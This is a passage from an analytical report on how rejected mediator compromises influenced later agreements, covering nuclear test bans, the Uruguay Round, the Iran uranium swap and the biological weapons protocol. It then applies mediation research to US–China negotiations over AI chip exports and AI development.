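Dean also explained that the United States wanted one inspection for every five tremors that instruments could not identify. Soviet scientists estimated that their territory had at most 60 such tremors a year, which gave 12 inspections. American scientists thought there might be 100, which gave 20. Better instruments had since reduced the number of inspections sought to between eight and ten. Dean thought two or three inspections would amount to one in practice, because the United States would never want to use its last one and would face an argument each time it tried to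 use another.

The Soviet figure was not derived this way. Khrushchev said that inspection was unnecessary and that he was offering it solely to get an agreement. The number did not come from the eight neutral states either. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* dates a Soviet offer of three inspections to August 1960, when the Americans were asking for 20. Moscow withdrew that offer in 1961 and renewed it a year later, so if three was a focal point, the Soviet government had created it.

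Talks in New York in January 1963 ended without agreement, and in February the United States lowered its demand to seven inspections. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes both three and seven as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. Dean's arithmetic does not really contradict this, because it began from a ratio of one inspection to five tremors, and no seismologist could have shown that one in five was enough or that one in ten was too few. Kennedy administration officials also disagreed about the number, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

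The two sides were only four inspections apart, and a mediator might have proposed five, but they also disagreed about what to settle first. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, explained the impasse in a joint letter to Khrushchev in April, which appears in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). The Soviet government wanted to fix the number first and thought the rest would follow easily. The Western governments would not fix a number until they knew how inspections would work, because seven visits under restrictive rules might be less useful than three under generous ones. Each side also feared making a concession without getting a treaty in return.

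The letter took up the neutral states' idea of agreeing on a total number of inspections over several years, which each side could draw on as needed. A newspaper report of April 1963, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the Western offer at 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, though the State Department said nobody had discussed a specific number. In a memorandum submitted on 10 June, Ethiopia, Nigeria and the United Arab Republic proposed three or four effective inspections a year, or a matching total over several years. The memorandum appears in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Rapport de la Conférence du Comité des dix-huit puissances sur le désarmement* (1963). The same day, the three nuclear powers announced their own talks in Moscow.

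Khrushchev opened those talks on 15 July by withdrawing even the offer of two or three inspections. Averell Harriman, the American envoy, reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev explained this by comparing Western inspectors to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman did not argue for long. Both sides turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which required no inspectors on anyone's territory. They initialled the treaty on 25 July and signed it on 5 August.

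The 1963 treaty has no scientific commission, no shared stations and no inspections, so almost nothing in it comes from the eight-nation plan. The partial ban came from a Western proposal that had also been refused. Before 1960, the United States had suggested starting with a ban on atmospheric tests, and in August 1962 it and Britain submitted a draft for a partial ban. Barrington had spoken against a partial ban, arguing that it was unlikely to last. It did last, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Partial Test Ban Treaty* notes that the nuclear powers went on to carry out hundreds of underground tests.

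After concluding the treaty, the three powers praised the Geneva conference's contribution. This is weak evidence of influence, because they could have praised the conference even if it had made little difference. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* emphasises that both superpowers wanted to ease tensions after the missile crisis and faced public outcry over fallout. Those pressures probably explain why there was a treaty in 1963, while the inspection dispute explains why it covered only three environments. The eight may have kept the talks from collapsing in 1962, but there is no way to test whether the talks would have survived without them.

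### The Group of Scientific Experts

The memorandum's technical design seems to have had more influence than its politics. In 1976 Sweden, one of the eight, persuaded the Geneva disarmament conference to set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could exchange seismic data. Its members were mostly seismologists, from both alliances and from neutral states. Governments told the group not to judge whether the resulting system would be good enough to verify a test ban, and this probably helped it survive the worst years of the Cold War. The experts ran worldwide trials of the system in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995.

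Negotiators then built on this work in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Daley cites the group as evidence that joint technical testing can come before political agreement, but adds that its work took two decades and could rely on existing arms-control institutions.

Under the 1996 treaty, countries own and operate the monitoring stations on their own soil and send the data to an international centre in Vienna. The eight had outlined much the same arrangement in 1962. On inspections, the treaty is closer to Dean's reading than to Tsarapkin's, because a country must admit inspectors if at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council approve the inspection.

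Despite the similarity, the negotiators of the 1990s may have reached the design independently of the memorandum, since anyone who needs worldwide seismic data from suspicious governments is likely to arrive at national stations and a common data centre. The end of the Cold War made a complete ban negotiable, and the seismologists' work meant that diplomats did not have to design the monitoring system from scratch. The treaty has still not entered into force, because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

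### The Dunkel draft in the Uruguay Round

The Uruguay Round of trade negotiations began in 1986 under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and more than 100 governments eventually took part. Its hardest dispute was over farming. The European Community guaranteed its farmers high prices and subsidised the export of the surplus. The United States and a group of other farm exporters wanted deep cuts in this support. Ministers meant to finish the round in Brussels in December 1990, but the talks broke down over agriculture.

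Arthur Dunkel, the Swiss head of the GATT secretariat, then took over much of the drafting. On 20 December 1991 he presented a complete agreement of more than 400 pages, officially called the Draft Final Act. Negotiators had already agreed on much of the wording, and Dunkel and the chairs of the negotiating groups chose the rest themselves. Their terms for agriculture were to convert import quotas into tariffs and to cut tariffs and subsidies by set percentages.

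European ministers refused the draft's farm chapter within days, objecting in particular that it would treat direct payments to farmers as support that governments had to cut. Japan and South Korea refused to replace their restrictions on rice imports with tariffs. The United States was willing to work from the draft but disliked other parts, including the plan for a permanent trade organisation. Indian farmers protested against the draft's patent rules, which they feared would cover seeds.

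In January 1992 Dunkel proposed that governments base their detailed tariff offers on the existing text and change that text only in specific places and by general agreement. He did not write a second draft, so the refused one remained the default. A government that wanted to reopen one chapter had to persuade all the others, and it risked having them reopen the chapters it liked.

The decisive changes came from the two largest parties. In November 1992, American and European negotiators met at Blair House, the American president's guest house in Washington, and agreed to soften the farm chapter. They exempted payments to farmers under programmes that limit production, and reduced one of the percentages. France demanded more, and in December 1993 the two sides eased the timetable for cutting export subsidies. Japan and South Korea won special treatment for rice. Ministers signed the result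 in Marrakesh in April 1994. For developed countries, the main farm terms compare as follows:

| Term | Dunkel's draft, 1991 | Outcome, 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cut in farm tariffs | 36% | 36% |
| Cut in domestic support | 20%, product by product | 20%, on the total |
| Cut in spending on export subsidies | 36% | 36% |
| Cut in the volume of subsidised exports | 24% | 21% |

Even more of the draft survived outside agriculture. Negotiators made only a few changes to the agreement on intellectual property and kept the new system for settling disputes, under which a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to set it aside. Dunkel's Multilateral Trade Organization became the World Trade Organization, with few changes besides the name.

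Of the four cases, Dunkel's draft offers the best evidence that a refused compromise can shape an agreement. But counting the pages that survived into the final agreement overstates his part, because the parties had written most of them before December 1991. The farm percentages are better evidence of his influence, because he had to supply them when the governments could not agree. Three of the four percentages did not change, though the Blair House exemptions made the cut in domestic support much easier to meet.

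Other pressures explain why the Europeans changed their position. In May 1992 the Community reformed its own farm policy, partly because the surpluses had become so expensive. It cut the guaranteed price of cereals by nearly a third and compensated farmers with direct payments. That autumn the United States threatened 200% duties on European white wine in a separate dispute over oilseeds. The American negotiators' authority from Congress also expired in December 1993, which gave everyone a deadline. These pressures don't explain why the final figure for tariffs was 36%. It was probably kept because it was already in the text, and changing it would have meant renegotiating it with everyone.

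### The Tehran Declaration on Iran's uranium

Uranium enrichment increases the share of the isotope uranium-235. Nuclear power stations typically need 3% to 5%, while a bomb needs about 90%. In 2009 Iran was enriching to about 3.5%, in defiance of UN Security Council resolutions, and said its purposes were peaceful. It was also running out of fuel, enriched to nearly 20%, for a research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes.

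In October 2009 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, proposed a swap with American, French and Russian support. Iran would send 1,200 kilograms of its low-enriched uranium abroad and later receive fuel for the reactor. The swap appealed to Washington because it would leave Iran, for a while, with too little uranium for a bomb. Iran's negotiators accepted the idea in principle, but the government in Tehran then refused to give up the uranium before the fuel arrived.

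Brazil and Turkey, which both held seats on the Security Council, tried to address that objection. On 17 May 2010 their leaders announced a declaration with Iran. Iran would deposit 1,200 kilograms of uranium in Turkey, where it would remain Iranian property while the IAEA monitored it. In return, Iran would receive 120 kilograms of reactor fuel within a year. If the other side broke the terms, Turkey would send the uranium back.

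Iran had signed the declaration, but the United States rejected it. The three governments had agreed on where to keep the uranium but had left the amount at 1,200 kilograms, and the main American objection was that this was now a smaller share of Iran's stock. It had been roughly three quarters in October, but Iran had kept enriching, and it was now about half. The rest would be enough for a bomb if Iran enriched it further. In February Iran had also begun enriching to nearly 20% itself, and the declaration did not require it to stop.

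Timing also contributed to the refusal, because American diplomats had already spent months winning Russian and Chinese support for new sanctions. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton announced an agreed draft the day after the declaration. The Security Council adopted the sanctions on 9 June as Resolution 1929. Twelve members voted in favour, Brazil and Turkey voted against, and Lebanon abstained.

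Brazilian officials felt that Washington had misled them. In a letter of 20 April, President Obama had described the transfer of 1,200 kilograms as a way to build confidence and mentioned storage in Turkey as a possible compromise. But the letter also said the United States would continue to pursue sanctions. The mediators seem to have mistaken an old offer for the minimum Washington would accept by then. They could have checked by asking what would happen if Iran accepted exactly these terms in May, although the American government might not have answered directly.

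Several elements of the declaration reappear in the nuclear deal of July 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium for 15 years. In December 2015 it shipped about 11,000 kilograms to Russia in exchange for natural uranium. The deal also provided for fuel for the Tehran reactor and allowed Iran to continue low-level enrichment.

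The IAEA's plan of October 2009 already included sending uranium abroad and supplying the reactor, so neither idea originated with the declaration. The declaration also affirmed Iran's right to enrich, but Iran had always insisted on this, and American negotiators conceded a limited version of it only after secret talks that Oman hosted from 2012. Brazil and Turkey's one distinctive contribution, storing the uranium in Turkey with a right of return, was later dropped.

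The 2015 deal has strong explanations that do not involve the declaration. Sanctions on Iran's oil and banks became much harsher in 2012, and in 2013 Iranian voters elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on ending the country's isolation. Iran's enrichment programme had also grown to about 19,000 centrifuges, which made waiting riskier for Washington. A defender of the declaration could still argue that it was worth accepting because it would have removed half of Iran's enriched uranium in 2010, when the stock was far smaller. But that does not show that the refusal influenced later events.

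### The chairman's text on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance. After the Cold War, evidence emerged that the Soviet Union had run an enormous secret programme while a member. In 1994 the members set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol that would add inspections and other measures.

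The group worked for six years on a shared draft in which square brackets marked the disputed passages. In early 2001, many brackets remained. Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat who chaired the talks, then wrote a version without them, choosing compromise wording wherever delegations disagreed. Under this text, countries would declare their most relevant laboratories and production plants. A new international organisation would make routine visits to randomly chosen declared sites and could investigate if one country accused another of a violation.

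On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text and that further redrafting would not help. The administration of George W. Bush argued that visits would endanger commercial secrets and biodefence work without catching a determined cheat, who could leave the illegal laboratory off the list. American officials also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls on biological equipment. Several other governments also had objections. Iran, for example, wanted fewer restrictions on trade in biotechnology. But most delegations that spoke in July wanted to finish the protocol that summer.

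Both American complaints had some basis. Tóth had made the visits less intrusive to satisfy governments worried about secrets, and each change made the text less useful for detecting violations. A compromise between strong and weak inspection can strike one side as both too burdensome and not useful enough.

Very little of the Tóth text survived. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the convention's members could agree only to suspend their conference for a year. In 2002 they settled for annual discussions of national laws, laboratory security and codes of conduct for scientists. They added a small support office in 2006, and in 2022 set up a working group whose remit again included verification. Daley notes that the convention still had no standing verification regime as of August 2026. Specialists still use the text as a reference, but governments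 have not adopted its central provisions in 25 years.

Explanations for the rejection include the new administration's general distrust of arms-control treaties and pressure from the pharmaceutical industry. Daley mentions disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls, and also a physical difficulty, drawing on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the building around it may contain many legitimate secrets. A more sympathetic American government might have signed in 2001, but the inspection system could still have missed a hidden laboratory.

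### Comparing the cases

| Compromise | Who refused what | What survived | What else could explain the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-nation memorandum, 1962 | Each side accepted it in public and refused the other's reading on inspections | Nothing specific in the 1963 treaty; a similar monitoring design in 1996 | Missile crisis, fallout, a Western draft for a partial ban; later, the end of the Cold War |
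| Dunkel draft, 1991 | The European Community, Japan and South Korea refused farm terms | Most of the text and three of four farm percentages | Prior agreement on many chapters, European farm reform, an American deadline |
| Tehran Declaration, 2010 | The United States refused terms that Iran had signed | Nothing that was new in it | The 2009 plan, sanctions, Iran's 2013 election, talks in Oman |
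| Protocol text on biological weapons, 2001 | The United States refused the whole approach | Almost nothing | A new administration, industry's objections, the difficulty of inspecting biology |

Of the four compromises, the Dunkel draft did best. It was the only one where the main objections concerned a few separable terms and all the major parties still wanted an agreement. Mahley rejected the biological protocol's whole approach, so its supporters had no particular clause to renegotiate. The test-ban case falls between these two, because the parties could drop underground testing and sign the rest. That option may not exist when the part that needs inspection is the whole point of the agreement.

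These cases are a biased sample, however, because they are famous. Historians write about compromises that led to treaties or failed dramatically, while a proposal that two governments read, declined and forgot may leave only a memo in an archive. The mediators and delegates who wrote the best-known accounts often had reputations to protect, as Barrington did. Long drafts can also seem more influential than they were, since a 400-page text is bound to resemble a later agreement somewhere.

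To estimate how often refused proposals matter, a researcher would have to list every compromise that third parties proposed in some set of disputes, without knowing how the disputes ended, and then trace what became of each one. The rate would probably be lower than these four cases suggest, because most of the proposals not covered here likely had no visible effect.

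## Choosing the mediator, the channel and the working method

Brazil and Turkey persuaded Iran to sign a declaration in 2010 but misjudged what Washington would still accept. Arthur Dean and Vasily Kuznetsov left the same conversation in 1962 with different numbers of inspections in mind, and no neutral party had taken notes. A better choice of mediator or procedure might have prevented both mistakes. Political scientists have mostly asked whether a mediator should be neutral, and the answer seems to depend on what the mediator is trying to convince each side of.

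### Why a government may ignore a neutral mediator's warning

Mediators often urge a government to concede by warning that its opponent will otherwise fight or walk out. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that this warning is more credible when the mediator sympathises with the government being warned. In 1982, after Argentina had seized the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to tell General Galtieri, Argentina's ruler, that Britain would fight. Galtieri did not believe it, and Britain fought. Kydd's explanation is that Haig sympathised with Britain and would have given the same warning if the British had been bluffing. In 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia, Russian officials told Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that Russia had no reason to exaggerate the threat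 because it sympathised with Serbia.

In Kydd's model, one government likes the status quo but doesn't know whether its opponent would rather fight than accept it. The mediator has imperfect information about this and can report it honestly or lie. The government then makes an offer, and the opponent either accepts it or fights. Larger offers make a fight less likely, so a mediator who cares only about avoiding one will always say the opponent would rather fight than accept the status quo. A government that understands this will ignore the warning.

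Kydd's illustrative numbers show how strongly a mediator can be tempted to lie. The government holds 60% of whatever is in dispute and would have a 40% chance of winning a fight. It thinks there is an even chance that the opponent would accept the status quo, and the mediator's information is right 60% of the time. If the mediator learns that the opponent is probably bluffing and says so, the government offers the opponent 50%, and the risk of a fight is 20%. If the mediator lies and is believed, the offer rises to about 58% and the risk falls to about 3%. Honesty is worthwhile for the mediator only if it cares about the terms at least 78% as much as the government does, assuming a fight would be equally bad for both. A mediator who cares much more than the government does will instead call a determined opponent weak.

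In the chip dispute, a mediator might warn Washington that China will cut off gallium unless the United States loosens its controls. Switzerland would have a reason to say this whether or not it was true. The warning would be more believable from Japan, an American ally that restricts its own exports of chipmaking machines and would presumably prefer that Washington concede less. Beijing might likewise need to hear about American resolve from a friend of China. This suggests using two mediators, though Kydd points out that a government's close friends often know little about its opponent.

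Other researchers have qualified the result. Some dispute the Kosovo example, arguing that Russia no longer shared Milosevic's aims by then. Robert Rauchhaus found in a similar model that neutral mediators can be credible about resolve, but his neutral mediator prefers an outcome between the two possible settlements, whereas Kydd's does not care about the terms. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, add that democratic mediators risk more by lying because a free press is more likely to expose them.

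Kydd also objected to the kind of theory that Hörner, Morelli and Squintani later applied to mediation, in which the mediator keeps the parties honest by sometimes letting talks fail. He argued that a real mediator who knew enough to prevent the failure would probably do so.

### Vouching for a government that might cheat

An agreement to slow AI development raises a different problem, because each government fears being the only one to comply. The mediator has to reassure each side about the other's intentions, and a biased mediator no longer helps.

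*The Honest Broker* (Kydd, 2005) models mediation as a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. A player who cooperates while the other defects gets less than 0. The defector gets more than 1 if untrustworthy and at most 1 if trustworthy, so a trustworthy player has no reason to cheat a partner who cooperates. The mediator knows something about how each player has behaved before, and must be willing to say "don't trust them" when it believes that.

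A biased mediator won't warn that the side it favors may break an agreement, and a mediator who wants cooperation above all won't give that warning about either side. To be credible, the mediator has to prefer no agreement to one that only one side keeps. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd, 2006) concluded that in a single round of talks, a credible mediator must care about the issue, prefer a moderate outcome and not be too averse to conflict. A wish to keep a reputation for honesty can make up for limited bias or indifference.

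Both governments would probably distrust assurances from an organisation that campaigns for a pause in AI development, because they would suspect it of vouching for any agreement it could get them to sign. A professional mediation organisation has more reason to be careful, since vouching for a bad agreement could lose it future clients. But neither kind of mediator can vouch for much without evidence of what the two countries' data centres are doing.

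### What happened in past crises

Mediation took place in 30% of international crises from 1918 to 1996, according to a count cited by Fey and Ramsay. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues, 2006) compared mediators' methods using the International Crisis Behavior project's records of crises from 1918 to 2001. It distinguished three styles that match Touval and Zartman's levels of activity: facilitation, formulation, and manipulation, in which the mediator adds rewards or pressure.

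Manipulation was the most effective style for getting the parties to a formal agreement and for abating the crisis. Facilitation was the most effective for reducing tension lastingly, which the project usually judges by whether the same adversaries have another crisis within five years. A plausible reason is that parties who sign under pressure may lose interest in the agreement once the pressure stops. Beardsley and his co-authors recommended a balance of styles.

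The finding about lasting calm is disputed. *Sticks and carrots for peace* re-examined the published evidence and found that crises with manipulative mediation were followed by more stability than crises with no mediation, though the difference faded after several years. It found no relationship between other mediation styles and stability. The claim that manipulative mediation is better at getting agreements signed looks more secure than the claim that those agreements break down sooner.

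Mediation's effectiveness is hard to judge because governments choose when to accept it. *Politics by Means Other than War* (Beardsley 2006) found that they tend to accept when a settlement is already within reach, which makes mediators look more effective than they are, or when they want to stall, which makes mediators look less effective. After adjusting for this, the study still found that mediation helps, particularly when well-resourced mediators use every tactic they have and neither party is stalling.

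None of these crises was about computer chips. No third party can put much pressure on the United States or China, so a mediator in the AI disputes will have to rely on facilitation and formulation, and will probably produce fewer signed agreements than the historical average for all mediators.

### The candidates

A mediator needs access to both governments and enough technical skill to write workable terms. Leverage helps, while a stake in the outcome can help or hurt, as Kydd shows with two models. Stroup (2026), in *Constructing the Legitimacy of Mediators*, argues that mediators build their legitimacy within particular relationships, so the judgments below could change.

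| Candidate | Access | Leverage | Technical skill | Stake in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General and chairs of UN talks | Good in Beijing, poor in Washington | Publicity and the votes of other states | Can call on the UN's scientific panel | A larger role for the UN |
| Switzerland | Good in both | Very little | Strong universities | Geneva's standing as a venue |
| Singapore | Good in both, but fragile | Little | Strong in testing and regulation | Very high: chips and trade |
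| United Arab Emirates | Good in both | Money and energy for data centres | Strong in building data centres, less so in safety | Very high: American chip licences |
| Kazakhstan | Member of both blocs | Little | Limited | Investment from both sides |
| Mediation organisations | Depends on personal contacts | None | Have to bring in experts | Reputation and funding |
| Scientific bodies | Good among researchers, uneven among officials | The authority of their findings | Strongest | Many members want more caution |

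The UN Secretary-General can get a hearing in Beijing, but the Trump administration has rejected the kind of global governance that the UN stands for. António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to continue any effort he began. Diplomats who chair UN negotiations have a lower profile and more practice in drafting. In 2025, Spanish and Costa Rican diplomats led the drafting of the terms for the UN's scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly adopted the terms without a vote, but the United States later opposed the panel's appointment.

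Switzerland is the obvious host. Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, has proposed quarterly talks between the US and Chinese governments in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland, led by Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. He drafted the plan with an AI model and doubts that it is politically feasible. Switzerland would only provide the venue, which may be the only role the two governments would accept.

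Singapore has the best mix of skills. Both sides know its diplomats, and in 2025 it brought together researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, to agree on priorities for AI safety research. But it is exposed to pressure from both governments, so proposing a draft that either disliked would be risky. The UAE joined Pax Silica in January 2026 and is building a huge data-centre campus that needs American licences, so Beijing might reasonably wonder how freely it could speak. Kazakhstan is less exposed to pressure over chips and hosted talks on Iran's nuclear programme in 2013, but it would have to borrow nearly all its technical expertise.

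Private organisations such as the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue can meet people a government does not want to be seen meeting, and a failed attempt embarrasses nobody. Stroup notes that the role of such organisations is increasingly questioned, while states such as Qatar, Türkiye and China itself are mediating more. Scientists are the best choice for factual questions, but they have less to offer on how many chips China should be allowed to buy.

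These candidates could work together, with the Swiss hosting, Singaporean diplomats drafting and scientists writing the technical annex. But each government might take its complaints to whichever mediator it finds most sympathetic, so one person should be in charge of the draft. Beardsley describes a series of mediators in the Congo war of 1998 to 2002, including the UN, the EU and several African states and organisations. All but South Africa failed, although a war with seven states and several rebel groups would have been hard for anyone to settle.

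### Official, semi-official and unofficial talks

In official talks, which diplomats call Track 1, governments can make commitments, but participants follow instructions and the other side may treat any remark as a change of position. In Track 1.5, serving officials take part in a private capacity alongside experts, so they can test an idea and deny that their government ever raised it. Track 2 talks don't include serving officials, and their participants can speak most freely. A mediator can use unofficial talks to find out what might work, but only officials acting for their governments can agree to it.

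The first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly from the American point of view. Presidents Biden and Xi had authorised them after meeting near San Francisco the previous November. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the large American delegation wanted to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation treated this as an academic worry and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

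Sullivan thought the Chinese officials found extreme risks abstract because China was focused on putting AI to use. Daniel Remler, who took part for the State Department, doubts that China was as ignorant of the risks or as uninterested in the most advanced AI as it claimed. If Remler is right, the Chinese delegation understood the American concern and chose to press its own. A mediator could have asked both governments beforehand what they intended to raise and given export controls a separate session. This might not have changed the outcome, but the Americans would have known what to expect.

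Six months later, in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a step Sullivan called "a breaking of the seal". The commitment still allows AI in other parts of nuclear command and control, such as early-warning systems, though some accounts describe it as a complete ban. It contains no means of checking compliance and did not cover chips. It probably required little concession from either government, since neither seems to have wanted a machine to make that decision.

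The incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the dialogue. This changed in the spring of 2026, when officials in both capitals became alarmed by what Anthropic's new model, Mythos, could do in cyberattacks. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, they quietly discussed an emergency channel, an idea that became the incident channel in September. A third party with a draft ready could have offered it at that point.

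Unofficial talks can continue when official ones stop. *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026) draws on a series of talks that has continued through two changes of American administration. Such meetings can also produce joint texts, such as the one from October 2025 in *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025). For the eighth round of that dialogue, former officials, academics and people from industry met in Beijing for four days.

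They agreed that American restrictions on the most advanced chips would probably continue, with some sales of less advanced ones. They recommended replacing broad restrictions with permits for uses that don't affect national security, and setting up a joint technical group to clarify the criteria for licences. On AI, they wanted a norm against cyberattacks by either country on the other's data centres. They also proposed that leading laboratories and safety experts hold a dialogue on loss of control, kept separate from disputes between the two governments. They thought making the two countries' testing methods compatible was more realistic than adopting one standard.

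They also dealt with a problem of translation. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, while Americans tend to use "AI security" for matters such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Two delegations could agree to cooperate on *anquan* but have different ideas of what they had promised. It is useful to clear this up in advance, and ministers rarely have time to do so.

The text has no chip numbers, no definition of a national security use and no way to check what a buyer does with a chip. It calls for unofficial talks to lead to semi-official and then official ones, but the participants could not make that happen. A mediator could use its vocabulary and list of topics in a first draft but would have to find the actual terms elsewhere.

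### How Camp David produced one text from two

In September 1978, Jimmy Carter invited President Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Prime Minister Menachem Begin of Israel to Camp David, the presidential country retreat. The main issues were Israel's withdrawal from Sinai, which it had captured from Egypt in 1967, and the future of the Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. Carter began as a facilitator. William Quandt of the White House staff recalled that Carter expected to clear up misunderstandings and reach broad principles within two or three days (Eilts, Lewis and colleagues, 1994, *Camp David Negotiations*).

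Sadat opened with a paper of maximum demands. The next morning, Begin objected to dozens of its points and said he would ask Sadat to withdraw it, according to the U.S. State Department's *Draft Summary of Meetings*. Carter suggested that Begin simply call it unacceptable. After two days of bitter meetings, Carter kept the two leaders apart and told each that the Americans would write a proposal.

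The single negotiating text is a method that the Harvard law professor Roger Fisher developed. According to Indisputably's *Symposium Book Club*, Fisher apparently suggested it to his friend and neighbour Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state. The mediator writes one draft and asks each side what is wrong with it. Neither side has to accept anything or produce a rival draft. The mediator keeps revising the text and asking again until it can't improve the draft further, and only then asks both sides for a yes or no.

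Harold Saunders of the State Department wrote the main draft on 9 September. Saunders, in *A Framework for Peace in the Middle East Agreed at Camp David*, worded it as though the leaders had already settled, with a blank for the closing date of the summit. The State Department's chronology shows what happened next:

- On 10 September, the Americans gave the draft to the Israelis in the afternoon and argued over it with them from 9.30 pm until 3 am. Vance kept a master copy recording which Israeli changes the Americans accepted.
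- On 11 September, Carter took Sadat through the revised version. Vance told the Israelis which of their suggestions were in it. That evening, Egypt's foreign minister complained that it retreated from earlier American positions.
- On 12 September, the Egyptians handed over written comments. Carter separately drafted terms for Sinai on a yellow pad, and Sadat read them and asked for only two changes.
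- On 13 September, Carter spent almost eleven hours redrafting the main text with one lawyer from each side, Aharon Barak for Israel and Osama el-Baz for Egypt.
- Over the next four days, Vance and Carter took further revisions back and forth. The leaders signed on the evening of 17 September.

Quandt remembered "some twenty versions", while other accounts give 23. The count depends on what one calls a version, particularly since there were two documents by the end.

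The Egyptians' complaint on 11 September shows a weakness in the procedure. They first saw the text after the Israelis had changed it, so they may have read the changes as concessions to Israel. A mediator can avoid this by giving both sides each version at the same time.

Samuel Lewis, the American ambassador to Israel, thought the drafting sessions with the two lawyers broke the deadlock over the West Bank. Begin trusted Barak's legal judgment and accepted wording from him that he would not have taken from Carter or Sadat. In an AI negotiation, the equivalent might be an engineer or lawyer each leader already relies on, and the mediator should ask for that person by name.

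On 15 September, Sadat prepared to leave. He told Vance that if he signed an agreement with Carter but Begin refused to sign, that agreement would become the starting point for further Egyptian concessions. Carter persuaded him to stay.

The drafts were only one reason the 1978 Camp David talks succeeded. Carter also offered aid and threatened to withdraw American friendship. Beardsley adds that Egypt and Israel had learned how damaging war was, and that Sadat had already shown he wanted peace by visiting Jerusalem in 1977. An American negotiator at the failed Camp David summit of 2000 wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that Carter had controlled the text, whereas the 2000 summit "ran us". But the later summit also had to deal with Jerusalem, which the 1978 agreements had left aside.

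Weaker mediators have also used the single-text method. At the UN's conference on the law of the sea, committee chairs with no leverage over the great powers issued a single text in 1975, and delegates revised it until they adopted a convention in 1982. The United States refused to sign the convention, mainly because of the rules on deep seabed mining.

The Camp David decision most relevant to the AI disputes may be splitting the text. Begin would not accept a single document covering both Sinai and the Palestinian territories, and Carter persuaded Sadat to accept two independent ones. Egypt's delegation repeatedly tried to join them again. Egypt and Israel signed their peace treaty in March 1979, while the talks on Palestinian self-government failed. Separate texts on chips and AI development would similarly allow agreement on one if talks on the other stalled. Beijing may object that this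 leaves the chip controls in place, so a mediator who proposes the split will have to include something in the first text that China wants for its own sake.

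## Drafting a compromise on chip sales and access to compute

Offering more American chips may not be enough to persuade China to agree to a separate text on chips. From December 2025 to May 2026, the US government approved the sale of more than 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). By late August only about 20,000 had reportedly reached mainland China, mostly because the Chinese government held up the purchases. A drafter therefore has to consider what else the two governments could exchange.

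### What the two governments could trade

- Chip quality. American rules score a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations it can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H200, the chip at the centre of the recent deals, scores about 16,000.
- Quantity, either as a fixed number or as a share of American sales.
- Buyers and uses, such as a hospital network but not an army laboratory.
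- Rented access to chips in data centres outside China.
- Machines for making chips.
- Rare earths and other minerals, whose export Beijing controls.
- Tariffs, which both governments impose.
- Time limits on any of these, including how much notice a government must give before changing its rules.

Some of these concessions are much easier to take back than others. Washington can cut off access to a rented chip within days, but it can't recall a sold chip that is already running in Shenzhen. A chipmaking machine keeps producing chips for years, even if the seller comes to regret the sale. Rental is therefore the least risky concession for Washington and machines the most risky, and Beijing presumably values machines most and rental least.

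### The H20 and H200 deals

Nvidia designed the H20 in late 2023 to stay within American export limits. It has too little computing power to train large models well, but its memory suits it to running them, as Rhodium Group explains in *Back to the Future*. On 9 April 2025, the day Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%, his administration told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence. In July it promised to grant the licences. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US Treasury 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. Trump had asked for 20%, as Bauerle Danzman recounts in *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026).

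Even in Washington, it was unclear what China had given in return. Commerce Secretary Lutnick suggested that the US had allowed H20 sales in exchange for rare-earth magnets, but Treasury Secretary Bessent had told the Senate there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) objected that the levy paid to the Treasury does nothing for security. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* noted that in September China's internet regulator again told companies not to buy Nvidia's chips. A mediator's draft should state what each concession is given in exchange for, because neither government can hold the other to a bargain if its own ministers dispute the terms.

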